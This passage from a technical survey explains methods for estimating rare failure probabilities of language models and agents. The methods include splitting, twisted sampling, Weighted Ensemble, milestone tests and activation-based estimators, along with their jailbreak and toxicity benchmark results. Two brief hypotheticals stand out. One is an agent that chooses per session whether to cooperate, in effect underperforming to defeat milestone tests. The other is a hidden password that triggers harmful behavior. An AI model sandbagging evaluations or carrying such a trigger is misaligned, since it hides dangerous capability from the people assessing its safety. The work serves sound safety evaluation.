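5. Move each copy by a series of small random changes. The Metropolis–Hastings rule decides whether to accept each change, and it always rejects one that takes the score below the threshold.
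6. Return to step 2, and stop when the threshold reaches zero.

The moves in step 5 account for most of the computation, because each one requires a run of the model. Webb and colleagues often used 1,000 moves per particle. At that rate, the six-stage example takes about five million runs instead of 6,000, and its advantage over plain sampling drops from a factor of about 3,000 to less than four. For a failure with probability $10^{-12}$, splitting would still need only about 11 million runs.

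Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a failure exists, had already shown that failures were possible in 172 of 500 test cases and impossible in the other 328. Splitting found a failure in all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per case, compared with three seconds for splitting.

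They then tested splitting on image classifiers, the largest with about two million parameters. Its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. Rarer failures and larger images required more moves per particle.

If no failure exists, the threshold never reaches zero and the loop would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and return zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which in one experiment was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. A returned zero means that the estimate would have ended below the minimum if the run had continued. It does not bound the true probability, which could be higher if the particles had moved away from the failures. The collision network is a rare case where someone could check the zeros.

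The ten-token example from importance sampling shows how particles can miss a failure. The model fails on ten As, with probability $10^{-10}$, and on ten Bs, with probability about $10^{-7}$. Suppose the score is the number of As, except that ten Bs also score 10. With perfect moves, splitting would find the second failure, because about a fifth of the inputs that meet a threshold of eight As are all Bs. But moves that change one token at a time can't reach ten Bs from eight As without passing through inputs that score below the threshold. Splitting would then report about $10^{-10}$, which is a thousand times too low.

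Small changes are also harder to define for text than for pixels. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by splitting among activations instead of inputs. Another way to avoid it is to use the order in which a model writes.

### Learning which partial answers are promising

Partial answers, or prefixes, can also serve as the stages. Sequential Monte Carlo extends a population of prefixes, periodically copying those that seem likely to lead to the failure and dropping others. These prefixes are hard to identify because the first ten words of a harmful answer may look innocent to a judge.

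Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a function to do this. The ideal twist function $\psi_t$ is proportional to the probability that the original model, continuing from a given prefix of $t$ tokens, will end in a failure. If $p$ is the original model and $q$ is whatever distribution the next token comes from, the new token gives the prefix the weight

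$$w_t = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\cdot\frac{\psi_t(x_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

Here $\psi_0 = 1$, and at the last token the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, replaces $\psi_t$. After every token except the last, the program draws a new population from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights. To estimate the probability of failure, it averages the weights at each token and multiplies these averages together.

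Each twist appears in a numerator and then, one token later, in a denominator, so the twists cancel. Poor twists therefore make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, provided they are never zero for a prefix that could still lead to a failure.

The model in the earlier example opens compliantly once in 1,000 runs and then gives a harmful answer 80% of the time. A perfect twist is 0.8 after a compliant opening and 0 after a refusal. If the original model writes 1,000 openings, one complies on average, and the program fills the population with copies of it. But copying can't help with an event that is rare in a single step, so in 37% of the program's runs no opening complies and the estimate is zero.

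Zhao and colleagues fix this by using the twist to choose the tokens as well, making $q$ proportional to $p \times \psi_t$. Every opening then complies and has the weight $0.001 \times 0.8 = 8 \times 10^{-4}$, which is the right answer. Twisted sampling therefore combines splitting with importance sampling.

The training raises the twist's value on prefixes of failing answers and lowers it on prefixes that the current twist favors, so it needs failing answers to learn from. Zhao and colleagues get them from plain sampling when failures are common enough. Otherwise they get them from the sampler itself, but its first rounds may produce none if the failure is very rare.

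They also derive an upper bound, which requires one exact sample from the failures, meaning a failing answer drawn with the same relative probabilities that the original model gives to all its failing answers. The program puts this answer in the population, keeps it through every round of copying, and computes the estimate as usual. The average logarithm of this estimate is at least the logarithm of the true probability $P$. The estimate's reciprocal also averages no more than $1/P$, so 20 times the estimate exceeds $P$ in at least 95% of runs.

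This is an upper bound that needs no assumption about where the failures lie. But getting an exact sample by plain sampling takes about $1/P$ runs, and a harmful answer from a jailbreak or an altered model doesn't count as one. So the bound is of little use for a failure nobody has seen the model produce on its own.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues use neither a twist nor an altered model. In their method, Weighted Ensemble sampling, the original model writes every token, and each prefix carries a weight for the share of ordinary answers it represents:

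1. Start $N$ empty answers, each with weight $1/N$.
2. Let the original model extend each one to the next checkpoint, without changing its weight.
3. Sort the prefixes into bins according to some signal of where they are heading.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill a bin's places by drawing from its prefixes, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the copies.
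5. Repeat from step 2 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

For example, suppose that ten of 1,000 prefixes fall into a suspicious bin at the only checkpoint, and that each has a 10% chance of ending in a failure, while the other 990 have no chance. Each bin gets 500 places, so the ten prefixes are copied to fill 500 places, each with a weight of $0.01/500 = 2 \times 10^{-5}$. About 50 of these copies fail, and the estimate is $50 \times 2 \times 10^{-5} = 0.001$. Plain sampling with 1,000 answers would find one failure on average, with a relative standard error of 100%. Here the relative standard error is about 34%, mostly because the number of prefixes that reach the suspicious bin varies by chance.

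Suppose instead that one of the ten prefixes always leads to a failure and the other nine never do. There would still be about 50 failing answers, but all would come from that one prefix, and the error would be about as large as with plain sampling.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. Take a prefix with weight $w_i$ in a bin with total weight $W$ and $n$ places. On average it gets $n w_i/W$ copies, each with weight $W/n$, so the expected weight of its copies is

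$$n\cdot\frac{w_i}{W}\cdot\frac{W}{n} = w_i.$$

Copying therefore leaves every prefix's expected weight unchanged, and the original model writes what follows.

The bins do affect the variance. For large $N$, Liu and colleagues show that it is approximately $\sigma^2/N$, where each bin $b$ at each checkpoint contributes to $\sigma^2$ a term of the form

$$\frac{\pi_b^2}{\alpha_b}\,(U_b + V_b).$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the probability that an ordinary answer passes through the bin and $\alpha_b$ is the bin's share of the places. $V_b$ measures how much the prefixes in the bin differ in their chance of failing, and $U_b$ measures how much that chance will change before the next checkpoint. Good bins group prefixes with similar chances of failing, which keeps $V_b$ small. The best allocation gives each bin places in proportion to $\pi_b\sqrt{U_b+V_b}$, but nobody knows these values in advance, so Liu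 and colleagues share the places equally. Equal sharing can be worse than plain sampling if the bins are poorly chosen.

They tried two signals for the bins. The judge's score is useful late in an answer but not very informative after only the first few words. The model's activations may show earlier how an answer will turn out, so their preferred version clusters prefixes with similar activations at first and switches to the judge's score later.

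### The toxic-story test

The main test used a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, a classifier that scores toxicity, and a story opening about a girl who finds a huge old cabinet. Liu and colleagues ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. They estimated the reference probability, $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, from about a million plain samples.

The spread in this table appears to be the standard deviation between runs, since dividing plain sampling's variance by the square of the spread reproduces all five gains that Liu and colleagues report. They leave the gains for the first two methods blank, but the same calculation gives them. A gain below 1 means the method has a higher variance than plain sampling with the same number of samples.

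| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Zero rate | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | $1.37 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.31 \times 10^{-5}$ | 12.5% | 0.47 (calculated) |
| Altered model (Angell and colleagues) | $1.67 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.72 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10.9% | 0.63 (calculated) |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | $2.14 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.00 \times 10^{-5}$ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
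| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | $1.86 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.79 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, last token's activation in layer 3, then score | $1.19 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.93 \times 10^{-5}$ | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Weighted Ensemble, last token's activations in layer 3 and the final layer, then score | $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.07 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Weighted Ensemble, average layer 4 activation, then score | $1.29 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.00 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.9% | 2.16 |

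The spread is larger than the average in every row. The best version of Weighted Ensemble has a gain of about 2.2, so a tester could match it by drawing a little more than twice as many plain samples. Both competing methods did worse than plain sampling, as did Weighted Ensemble when it used only the judge's score.

Liu and colleagues emphasize how close the averages are to the reference, with errors from 1% to 73%, but the reference comes from only 13 toxic stories. Its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about $0.7 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ and contains every average except the one for random bins. Even an average over 40 runs of the best version has a standard error of about 25%, so an error of 1% is mostly luck.

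The method does nearly always return something. Plain sampling with 14,336 samples would return zero in about 84% of runs, while the best version had a zero rate of 2.9%. Since its variance is only about half as large, most of its runs probably return too little and a few return far too much. (If the zero rate is the share of runs that returned zero, the Weighted Ensemble figures fit 34 runs better than the stated 40.)

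The effective sample size, which Liu and colleagues report as a measure of quality, can make an estimate look far more precise than it is. It was 752 for the best version. An estimate based on 752 independent failures would have a relative standard error below 4%, but the actual spread was about 160% of the reference, as expected from less than half of one independent failure per run. The measure reflects how even the weights are but doesn't account for how many failing answers descend from the same few prefixes.

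Weighted Ensemble's clearest advantage appeared when the definition of toxicity changed. Liu and colleagues sampled from a different story opening, then lowered the classifier's cutoff and reused the samples. The lower cutoff raised the reference probability from $4.39 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.89 \times 10^{-4}$. The estimates from twisted sampling and Angell's method were about 60% too low, while those from the Weighted Ensemble versions that used activations were within about 2% of the reference. The samples from these versions still included the milder stories because the method had not pushed the model toward the original definition.

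### The jailbreak test

Liu and colleagues also gave harmful requests from StrongREJECT to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs per method. They estimated the reference probabilities from 10,000 answers drawn by plain sampling. The table gives the error of each method's average, and the last column gives the standard error plain sampling would have with the same five runs.

| Request | Reference | Twisted | Angell and colleagues | Weighted Ensemble, score only | Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | Plain sampling (calculated) |
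|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | $2.59 \times 10^{-2}$ | 54% | 31% | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate or harassment | $3.79 \times 10^{-2}$ | 79% | 44% | 46% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | $2.50 \times 10^{-3}$ | 100% | 129% | 61% | 26% | 28% |

Liu and colleagues' activation-based version beat the methods they compared it with. But these failures are common enough to estimate by plain sampling, which would probably have done about as well or better. The best evidence of an advantage is on illegal goods, the rarest of the three failures, where the variance between runs was about a fifth of plain sampling's. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only five runs.

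The comparison may have been unfair to the two rival methods, twisted sampling and Angell's. On the disinformation request, they produced harmful answers 1.6% and 2.3% of the time, respectively, less often than the unaltered model (2.6%). On the illegal goods request, twisted sampling produced no failures in any run. Both methods are supposed to make failures more common, so their settings probably suited these requests badly.

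### Milestones for agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal. Such tasks often have natural stages. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to estimate how likely an agent is to complete a dangerous task that it almost never finishes. The tester divides the task into milestones, starts the agent several times from a prepared state at the beginning of each, and multiplies the success rates:

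$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1}\mid M_i).$$

Here $M_i$ stands for reaching milestone $i$. The formula assumes that the agent can only succeed by passing every milestone in order.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ten multi-step tasks, using GPT-4o and, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone. When a run counted as a success only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone in order, the measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one task. When only the final answer mattered, it fell outside the interval for seven, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

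Højmark and colleagues attribute the low estimates to agents finding other routes to success. For example, an agent can solve crossword clues in any order, and a programmer can often fix bugs in several orders. They had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should have favored the method. For a dangerous capability, underestimating the probability is worse than overestimating it. The tasks also had success rates that 100 runs could measure, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about rare successes.

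Phuong and colleagues had a fallback for tasks that an agent can't complete even with milestones. The model proposes several next steps, ranked by probability, and an expert picks the first useful one. Picking the $i$-th proposal multiplies the estimate by $1/(i(i+1))$. Højmark and colleagues point out that this is importance sampling with the wrong weight, because the factor is at most one half even if every proposal would have worked. An agent that always succeeds in 20 steps would get an estimate of about one in a million. In their tests, the estimates were again too low and had little relation to the real success rates.

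### When every milestone test fails

A tester may see no successes at any milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what the tester can then conclude about an agent that keeps trying. They apply their results to one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, which had four milestones and ten failed runs at each.

If forty attempts at the whole task all fail, the 97.5% upper bound on the chance of success is 8.8%. If the forty failures are instead spread equally over four milestones, the bound is $0.088^4$, or about $6 \times 10^{-5}$, provided the milestone assumptions hold. This bound is far below $1/n$, and the difference comes entirely from those assumptions.

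The bound for repeated attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row to finish. With $B$ attempts at single milestones, such a run can end at $B-3$ different points, so the agent's chance of finishing is at most $(B-3) \times 6 \times 10^{-5}$. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, its chance stays below 1% for only up to ten attempts. An agent that saves its files as it goes is probably closer to the second case.

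Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state explicitly that the bound assumes that, after any history, the agent's chance of passing its next milestone is no higher than the chance measured from the prepared state. Milestone tests don't check this assumption. Suppose an agent decides at the start of each session whether to cooperate, cooperates in one session out of 100, and passes every milestone when it does. Tests from fresh sessions would find a 1% success rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives one in 10,000, but the agent actually completes the task in one session out of 100. The bound also assumes that the agent doesn't take shortcuts or other routes to the goal. Højmark and colleagues blame such routes for their seven misses.

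## Estimating from activations without finding a failure

Importance sampling and splitting among partial answers return zero unless they find a failure. But it is sometimes possible to estimate the probability without finding one. For the model that outputs SHA-256 hashes, treating the hash function as random gives any chosen output a probability of $2^{-256}$.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of possible inputs. If there are $2^{300}$ equally likely inputs, about $2^{44}$ of them should give the chosen output, and the actual number will typically differ from this by only one part in four million. If there are only $2^{40}$ inputs, almost certainly none of them gives the chosen output, so the true probability is almost certainly zero. If one does, the true probability is at least $2^{-40}$. Either way, the estimate of $2^{-256}$ is wrong for every output, although it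 is right on average over all of them. This kind of reasoning can give a sensible probability for a failure that nobody can find, but it can't show that the failure is impossible.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed a general version of this reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A person making an estimate treats quantities as independent unless they know of a reason not to, and revises the estimate if they find one later.

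Prime numbers illustrate this. Near one billion, about one number in 20.7 is prime. If $N$ and $N+2$ were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one $N$ in 429. But if $N$ is odd then so is $N+2$, which doubles the estimate to one in 215. Divisibility by 3 lowers it to one in 286, because the chance that neither number is divisible by 3 is four in nine for two independent numbers but only one in three for $N$ and $N+2$. Making the same correction for every larger prime gives about one in 325, which agrees closely with actual counts.

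These corrections moved the estimate both up and down. At each stage, the estimate was a best guess based on the structure found so far. It was never a bound, because an unnoticed dependence could still have raised it.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton applied the presumption of independence to the last activation of a language model, the vector of 512 numbers that determines the logits. Their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), has five steps:

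1. Run the model on $n$ ordinary inputs and record the last activation $v$ of each.
2. Whiten the activations. This means computing their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, finding a matrix $A$ with $AA^\top = \Sigma$, and replacing each $v$ with $u = A^{-1}(v-\mu)$. Every entry of $u$ then has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two entries are correlated.
3. Choose a direction $d$, a vector of length 1 that points toward activations producing the target token.
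4. Split each whitened activation into the part $a$ that lies along $d$ and the remainder $b = u - a$. Whitening ensures that these two parts are uncorrelated.
5. Combine the $a$ of every run with the $b$ of every run, and report the fraction of the $n^2$ combinations that produce the target token:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\big\}\Big|.$$

Here $S$ is the set of whitened activations for which the target's logit is highest. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, combining $a$ from one run with $b$ from another is as good as taking an activation from a new run.

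Suppose the model outputs the target token only when $a$ and $b$ are both in an unusual state, and each state occurs independently once in 10,000 runs. The probability of the token is then $10^{-8}$, so 65,536 runs have less than a 0.1% chance of producing it even once. But on average, about 6.6 of those runs will have the unusual $a$, and as many will have the unusual $b$. Recombining the runs by pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 produce the token, and this matches the true probability of $10^{-8}$.

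The smallest nonzero estimate QLD can return with 65,536 runs is $1/65{,}536^2$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$. Wu and Hilton chose their budget so that this minimum would fall below $10^{-9}$, the probability of their rarest tokens. The 4.3 billion combinations are much less informative than 4.3 billion separate runs. The 43 pairs in the example come from only about 13 unusual values, so the relative standard error is about 57%, compared with 15% for 43 independent failures.

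The shape of $S$ makes it unnecessary to check all 4.3 billion combinations one at a time. For each of the 48,261 rival tokens, the activations at which the target beats that rival fill one side of a flat boundary. $S$ is the overlap of all these half-spaces, so it has no holes or dents. For a given $b$, the values of $a$ that land in $S$ therefore form a single interval. The program sorts the $a$ values once, calculates the interval for each $b$, and counts the $a$ values inside it by binary search, which takes about 16 steps for each end. The total computation grows only slightly faster than $n$, and most of it is spent running the model. All target tokens can share the same runs, whereas the two importance samplers need new ones for each token.

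### Choosing the direction

The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent standard normal numbers. The table applies their formulas to a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$.

| The target token appears when | Runs needed for a reliable nonzero estimate |
|---|---|
| $a$ alone is large | $p^{-1}$, or a billion |
| $a + 2b$ is large | $p^{-5/9}$, or about 100,000 |
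| $a + b$ is large | $p^{-1/2}$, or about 32,000 |

Only the even split fits within 65,536 runs. This split is hard to get because $a$ covers one dimension of the activation and $b$ covers the other 511, so for most directions $b$ has nearly all the influence. Wu and Hilton therefore looked for an especially important direction and chose the one that points to the shortest whitened vector in $S$. If the whitened activations followed a bell curve, this vector would be the most likely of the activations that produce the target.

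The program finds it by repeated projection. It starts from some point, picks a token that scores higher than the target, and moves the point to the boundary where the two are tied. It repeats this until no token scores higher than the target, then moves the point 1% closer to the origin and starts again.

### When uncorrelated parts are not independent

Whitening removes correlation, which is only one kind of dependence. Suppose $a$ is a standard normal number, and $b$ is either $a$ or $-a$ with equal probability. The two are uncorrelated, because positive and negative products cancel out. But they are always equally far from zero, so $b$ is extreme whenever $a$ is. The sum $a+b$ is $2a$ half the time and zero otherwise, which gives

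$$\Pr[a+b>6] = \tfrac12\Pr[a>3] \approx 6.7\times10^{-4}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ were independent, their sum would be normal with variance 2, and the probability would be about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Assuming independence makes the estimate about 60 times too low, and more runs would only bring QLD's estimate closer to this wrong value.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose $(a, b)$ is a random point on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. The coordinates are again uncorrelated with variance 1, but a large $a$ forces $b$ to be small, so $a+b$ cannot exceed 2. QLD combines a large $a$ from one run with a large $b$ from another, so it estimates that the sum exceeds 2.5 about 4% of the time.

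Real models usually seem to show something like the second error. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's estimates were mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens. They attribute this to dependence that remains after whitening, since language models' activations have heavy tails and a few extreme entries. Wu and Hilton also tested QLD with far more than 65,536 runs. Its accuracy improved for a while, then leveled off below that of the importance samplers. An uneven split would stop mattering with enough runs, so they concluded that the remaining error came from the independence assumption.

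### A simpler extrapolation from the logits

Wu and Hilton also tried a baseline called Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). On each run, it records the target token's logit minus the highest logit, then fits a normal distribution to these differences. If their mean is $-12$ and their standard deviation is 2, the target token has the highest logit only when the difference reaches 0, which is six standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, this has a probability of about $10^{-9}$.

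A few thousand runs are enough to measure the mean and standard deviation accurately, but the estimate also assumes that the normal shape continues far beyond the data, which can't be checked from the data. In the experiments, the researchers replaced the normal tail with a similar formula that has four adjustable constants, and fitted the constants to the reference probabilities of other tokens. Someone estimating a real rare failure would not have such reference probabilities.

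GLD scored only about 5% better than giving every token the same well-chosen probability, on both the one-layer and the four-layer model. The score is a penalty that compares each estimate with its reference probability. QLD scored 32% better than the constant on the one-layer model and 18% better on the four-layer model. The results also depended on the inputs. On the four-layer model, QLD beat the constant by 42% on random English words but only 2% on hexadecimal strings.

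These figures probably understate what QLD can do. Parulekar and Liu found that the public code for choosing the direction treated some points on the correct side of a boundary as if they were on the wrong side. Fixing this error improved the results. Wu and Hilton had mentioned minor bugs in the same part of the code but did not expect them to matter.

However good the code is, QLD and GLD also require the activations on ordinary inputs to contain some information about a failure, even though they don't have to find one. Suppose one input in a billion contains a password that switches on harmful behavior, through a part of the network that otherwise does nothing. A sample of 65,536 ordinary inputs will almost certainly not include the password, so the recorded activations, and therefore the estimate, would be the same whether or not the password worked.

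### Splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu replaced the recombination step with a search through activation space. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), uses the same adaptive splitting that Webb and colleagues used, but makes small changes to activations instead of pixels.

The method first records the activations of 65,536 ordinary inputs and whitens them. It uses the activation just before the model's final normalization step, so that the search doesn't have to keep every vector at a fixed size. The score of an activation is the target's logit minus the highest rival logit, and an activation counts as a failure when its score reaches zero. The search starts with 2,000 of the recorded activations. About 40% of the current activations pass each threshold, so reaching a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 thresholds. After each threshold, each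 copy of a survivor makes 900 moves.

The moves need a formula for how common each activation is, because otherwise the copies could drift to activations that no ordinary input produces. Parulekar and Liu use a prior, an assumed distribution of whitened activations, that treats the 512 entries as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Its density looks like a normal curve in the middle but has much heavier tails. An entry exceeds 6 with probability $9 \times 10^{-4}$ under this prior, compared with $10^{-9}$ under a standard normal distribution.

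Each proposed move is

$$u' = u + h\,\nabla\log\pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$

where $\pi$ is the prior, $h$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise. A Metropolis–Hastings rule then accepts or rejects the move. The gradient pulls the activation back toward common values, while the rising thresholds push it toward failure. For this prior, the pull on an entry with value $u$ is $-6u/(5+u^2)$. At $u = 10$ that is about $-0.6$, whereas a normal prior would give $-10$. The heavy tails therefore leave the search much freer to explore extreme activations.

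This still assumes independence. QLD assumes that two parts of the activation are independent but takes the distribution of each part from real data, while GA-AMLS assumes that all 512 entries are independent and also assumes the shape of each entry's distribution. The advantage, Parulekar and Liu argue, is that the assumption is now an explicit formula that someone can test and replace.

### Bias and scatter

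Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS and QLD on Wu and Hilton's models and input distributions. GA-AMLS's estimates were centered closer to the reference probabilities, while QLD's tended to be too high. But GA-AMLS's errors varied more from token to token. Their standard deviation ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of about 1,300 depending on the model and inputs, compared with a factor of 4 to a factor of about 60 for QLD.

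The reference probabilities cover only a factor of 10,000. In Wu and Hilton's data, the best constant guess is typically off by a factor of about 14. So for some inputs, an individual GA-AMLS estimate is less accurate than a constant guess. The worst figures may be partly due to how the researchers chose the tokens, since for three of the ten combinations of model and inputs they added eight tokens that GA-AMLS had badly underestimated.

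Repeating the calculation does almost nothing to reveal these errors. Five runs on the same token usually agreed to within about 25%, even when all five were far from the reference. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance of the errors on a logarithmic scale. A tester who used the spread between repeated GA-AMLS runs as the uncertainty would greatly underestimate it.

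The most serious errors were estimates at least 1,000 times too low, mostly on hexadecimal strings. To find the cause, Parulekar and Liu changed the prior and estimated the probabilities of 12 tokens on the two-layer model.

| Prior | Hexadecimal tokens underestimated by a factor of 1,000 or more |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom (heaviest tails) | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the standard version) | 1 of 12 |
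| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
| Normal | 11 of 12 |

The pattern is strong evidence that the shape of the tail matters for these inputs. The shape made little difference on English words and Python tokens. The test does not show that three degrees of freedom is the best choice, because it counts only severe underestimates, and heavier tails could produce overestimates. The researchers also tried a prior in which several entries tend to be extreme together. This removed the one remaining severe underestimate, which fits their view that the independence assumption contributes to the problem. But a single token is very little evidence.

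Another possible cause was that the activations moved too little between thresholds. Parulekar and Liu think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because an activation's score became nearly unrelated to its earlier values within tens of moves, far fewer than the 900 it made. Their check covers only the region that the activations were already exploring, so it could not reveal a separate group of failures that none of them had reached.

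Even with a perfect match in the tails, the search can find an activation vector that produces the target token but that no input produces. GA-AMLS could then assign a positive probability to an output the model never gives. The opposite error is also possible, so its estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds. Parulekar and Liu state that the method does not certify safety.

GA-AMLS also takes much more compute than QLD. On the two-layer model, an estimate for one token took 408 seconds with GA-AMLS and 1.3 seconds with QLD. By the published operation counts, one GA-AMLS estimate uses about as much compute as eight million ordinary runs of that model. Plain sampling can use the same runs for every token, so the compute needed to estimate 256 tokens with GA-AMLS would be enough for about two billion runs, nearly half the number that produced the reference probabilities. The comparison should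 favor GA-AMLS more on larger models, since its search uses only the last step of the network and an ordinary run uses all of it.

### Carrying a distribution through the layers

QLD and GA-AMLS both begin with a sample of activations. The alternative is to calculate the distribution of activations from the network's weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for a much simpler kind of network. (Jacob Hilton is an author of this paper too, but its first author is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton.)

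The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple function to every entry, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The aim is to estimate the average output of one particular network over all inputs.

Their method, cumulant propagation, describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For two entries, the definition amounts to

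$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa[X]\,\kappa[Y] + \kappa[X,Y],$$

so $\kappa[X,Y]$ is the correction that the average of the product needs when $X$ and $Y$ are not independent. Higher-order cumulants do the same for larger groups of entries, and for a normal distribution they are all zero beyond the second order. Tracking cumulants up to some order $K$ and treating the rest as zero is therefore a version of the presumption of independence. A higher $K$ takes account of more kinds of dependence, at a higher cost. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had introduced the technique for arithmetic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications.

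With $K=2$, the calculation works as follows:

1. Start with the input's means, which are all 0, and its covariance matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.
2. At each weight matrix $W$, replace the mean vector $\mu$ with $W\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact.
3. At each ReLU, treat every entry as normal and calculate its new mean and variance from a formula. Multiply the covariance of each pair of entries by $c_i c_j$, where $c_i$ is the average slope of the function at entry $i$.
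4. After the last matrix, report the means.

Suppose two entries have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1 before a ReLU. Afterward, each has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. ReLU has slope 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so its average slope here is 0.5. The new covariance is the old one times this slope squared, or approximately $0.1 \times 0.5^2 = 0.025$. The exact value for two normal entries is 0.0258. For higher values of $K$, the same idea gives a longer formula.

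The normal approximation is reasonable because, in a network with wide layers and random weights, each entry is a sum of many small contributions. Such sums are close to normal by the central limit theorem, and they get closer as the width increases. Greater width does not help with quantities that involve the same entry more than once, such as its variance, which stays large however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these quantities separately and more precisely. When they removed this refinement and a smaller one, the error stopped shrinking with width.

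### Error and cost compared with sampling

For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, the mean squared error of cumulant propagation shrinks like $1/n^K$. To reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, plain sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of about $n^2$ operations each, or about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations in total. Wu and colleagues prove that the most efficient version of their algorithm needs about $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most about $1/n^2$ and that the network uses polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU.

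Their experiments used ReLU networks with widths up to 256. At width 256, the more efficient versions of cumulant propagation were about 1,000 times better than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better for networks with four. With eight hidden layers and $K = 4$, they were worse than sampling. The researchers conjecture that the error of cumulant propagation grows like $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. The error of plain sampling does not grow with depth.

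These comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding redundant ones that a better program could avoid. Cumulant propagation's advantage was smaller in running time, but it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers.

The theorem bounds only the squared error averaged over random networks, up to an unspecified constant, so it doesn't provide the kind of bound a safety test needs. A particular network could have a much larger error, and nothing in the calculation would show it.

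### The test on rare outputs

To create a rare event, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network with a function that equals 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. Their networks had four hidden layers of width 256. They tracked cumulants up to the third order and compared the result with 5,695 runs of plain sampling, which used a similar amount of compute.

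At probabilities around $2 \times 10^{-6}$, about a hundred times smaller than one in 5,695, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. Plain sampling would need about six million runs to match that. Cumulant propagation outperformed every alternative down to probabilities of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Below that, no method was much better than always estimating zero.

One of the alternatives, which resembled GLD, estimated the mean and variance of the final number by sampling, then assumed a normal tail. Its errors were about the same as when the mean and variance came from cumulant propagation, so most of the error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Estimating the third cumulant by sampling helped, and calculating it from the weights helped more.

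A standard correction to the normal curve shows why the third cumulant matters so much in the tail. Suppose a number has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1, which makes it slightly lopsided. The correction raises the probability of exceeding 3 by 44% and triples the probability of exceeding 5. If the third cumulant is $-0.1$ instead, the corrected probability of exceeding 5 is negative, which is impossible. That far into the tail, the correction is larger than the probability it corrects, so a calculation that stops at the third cumulant is unreliable. This is probably part of why the method fails for the rarest events.

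### From random to trained networks

Training adjusts weights together, so a trained network's weights are no longer independent, and the central limit argument may fail. For example, an entry that responds strongly to one unusual combination of inputs might be far from normally distributed. This matters for safety because a dangerous behavior could depend on the structure that training created.

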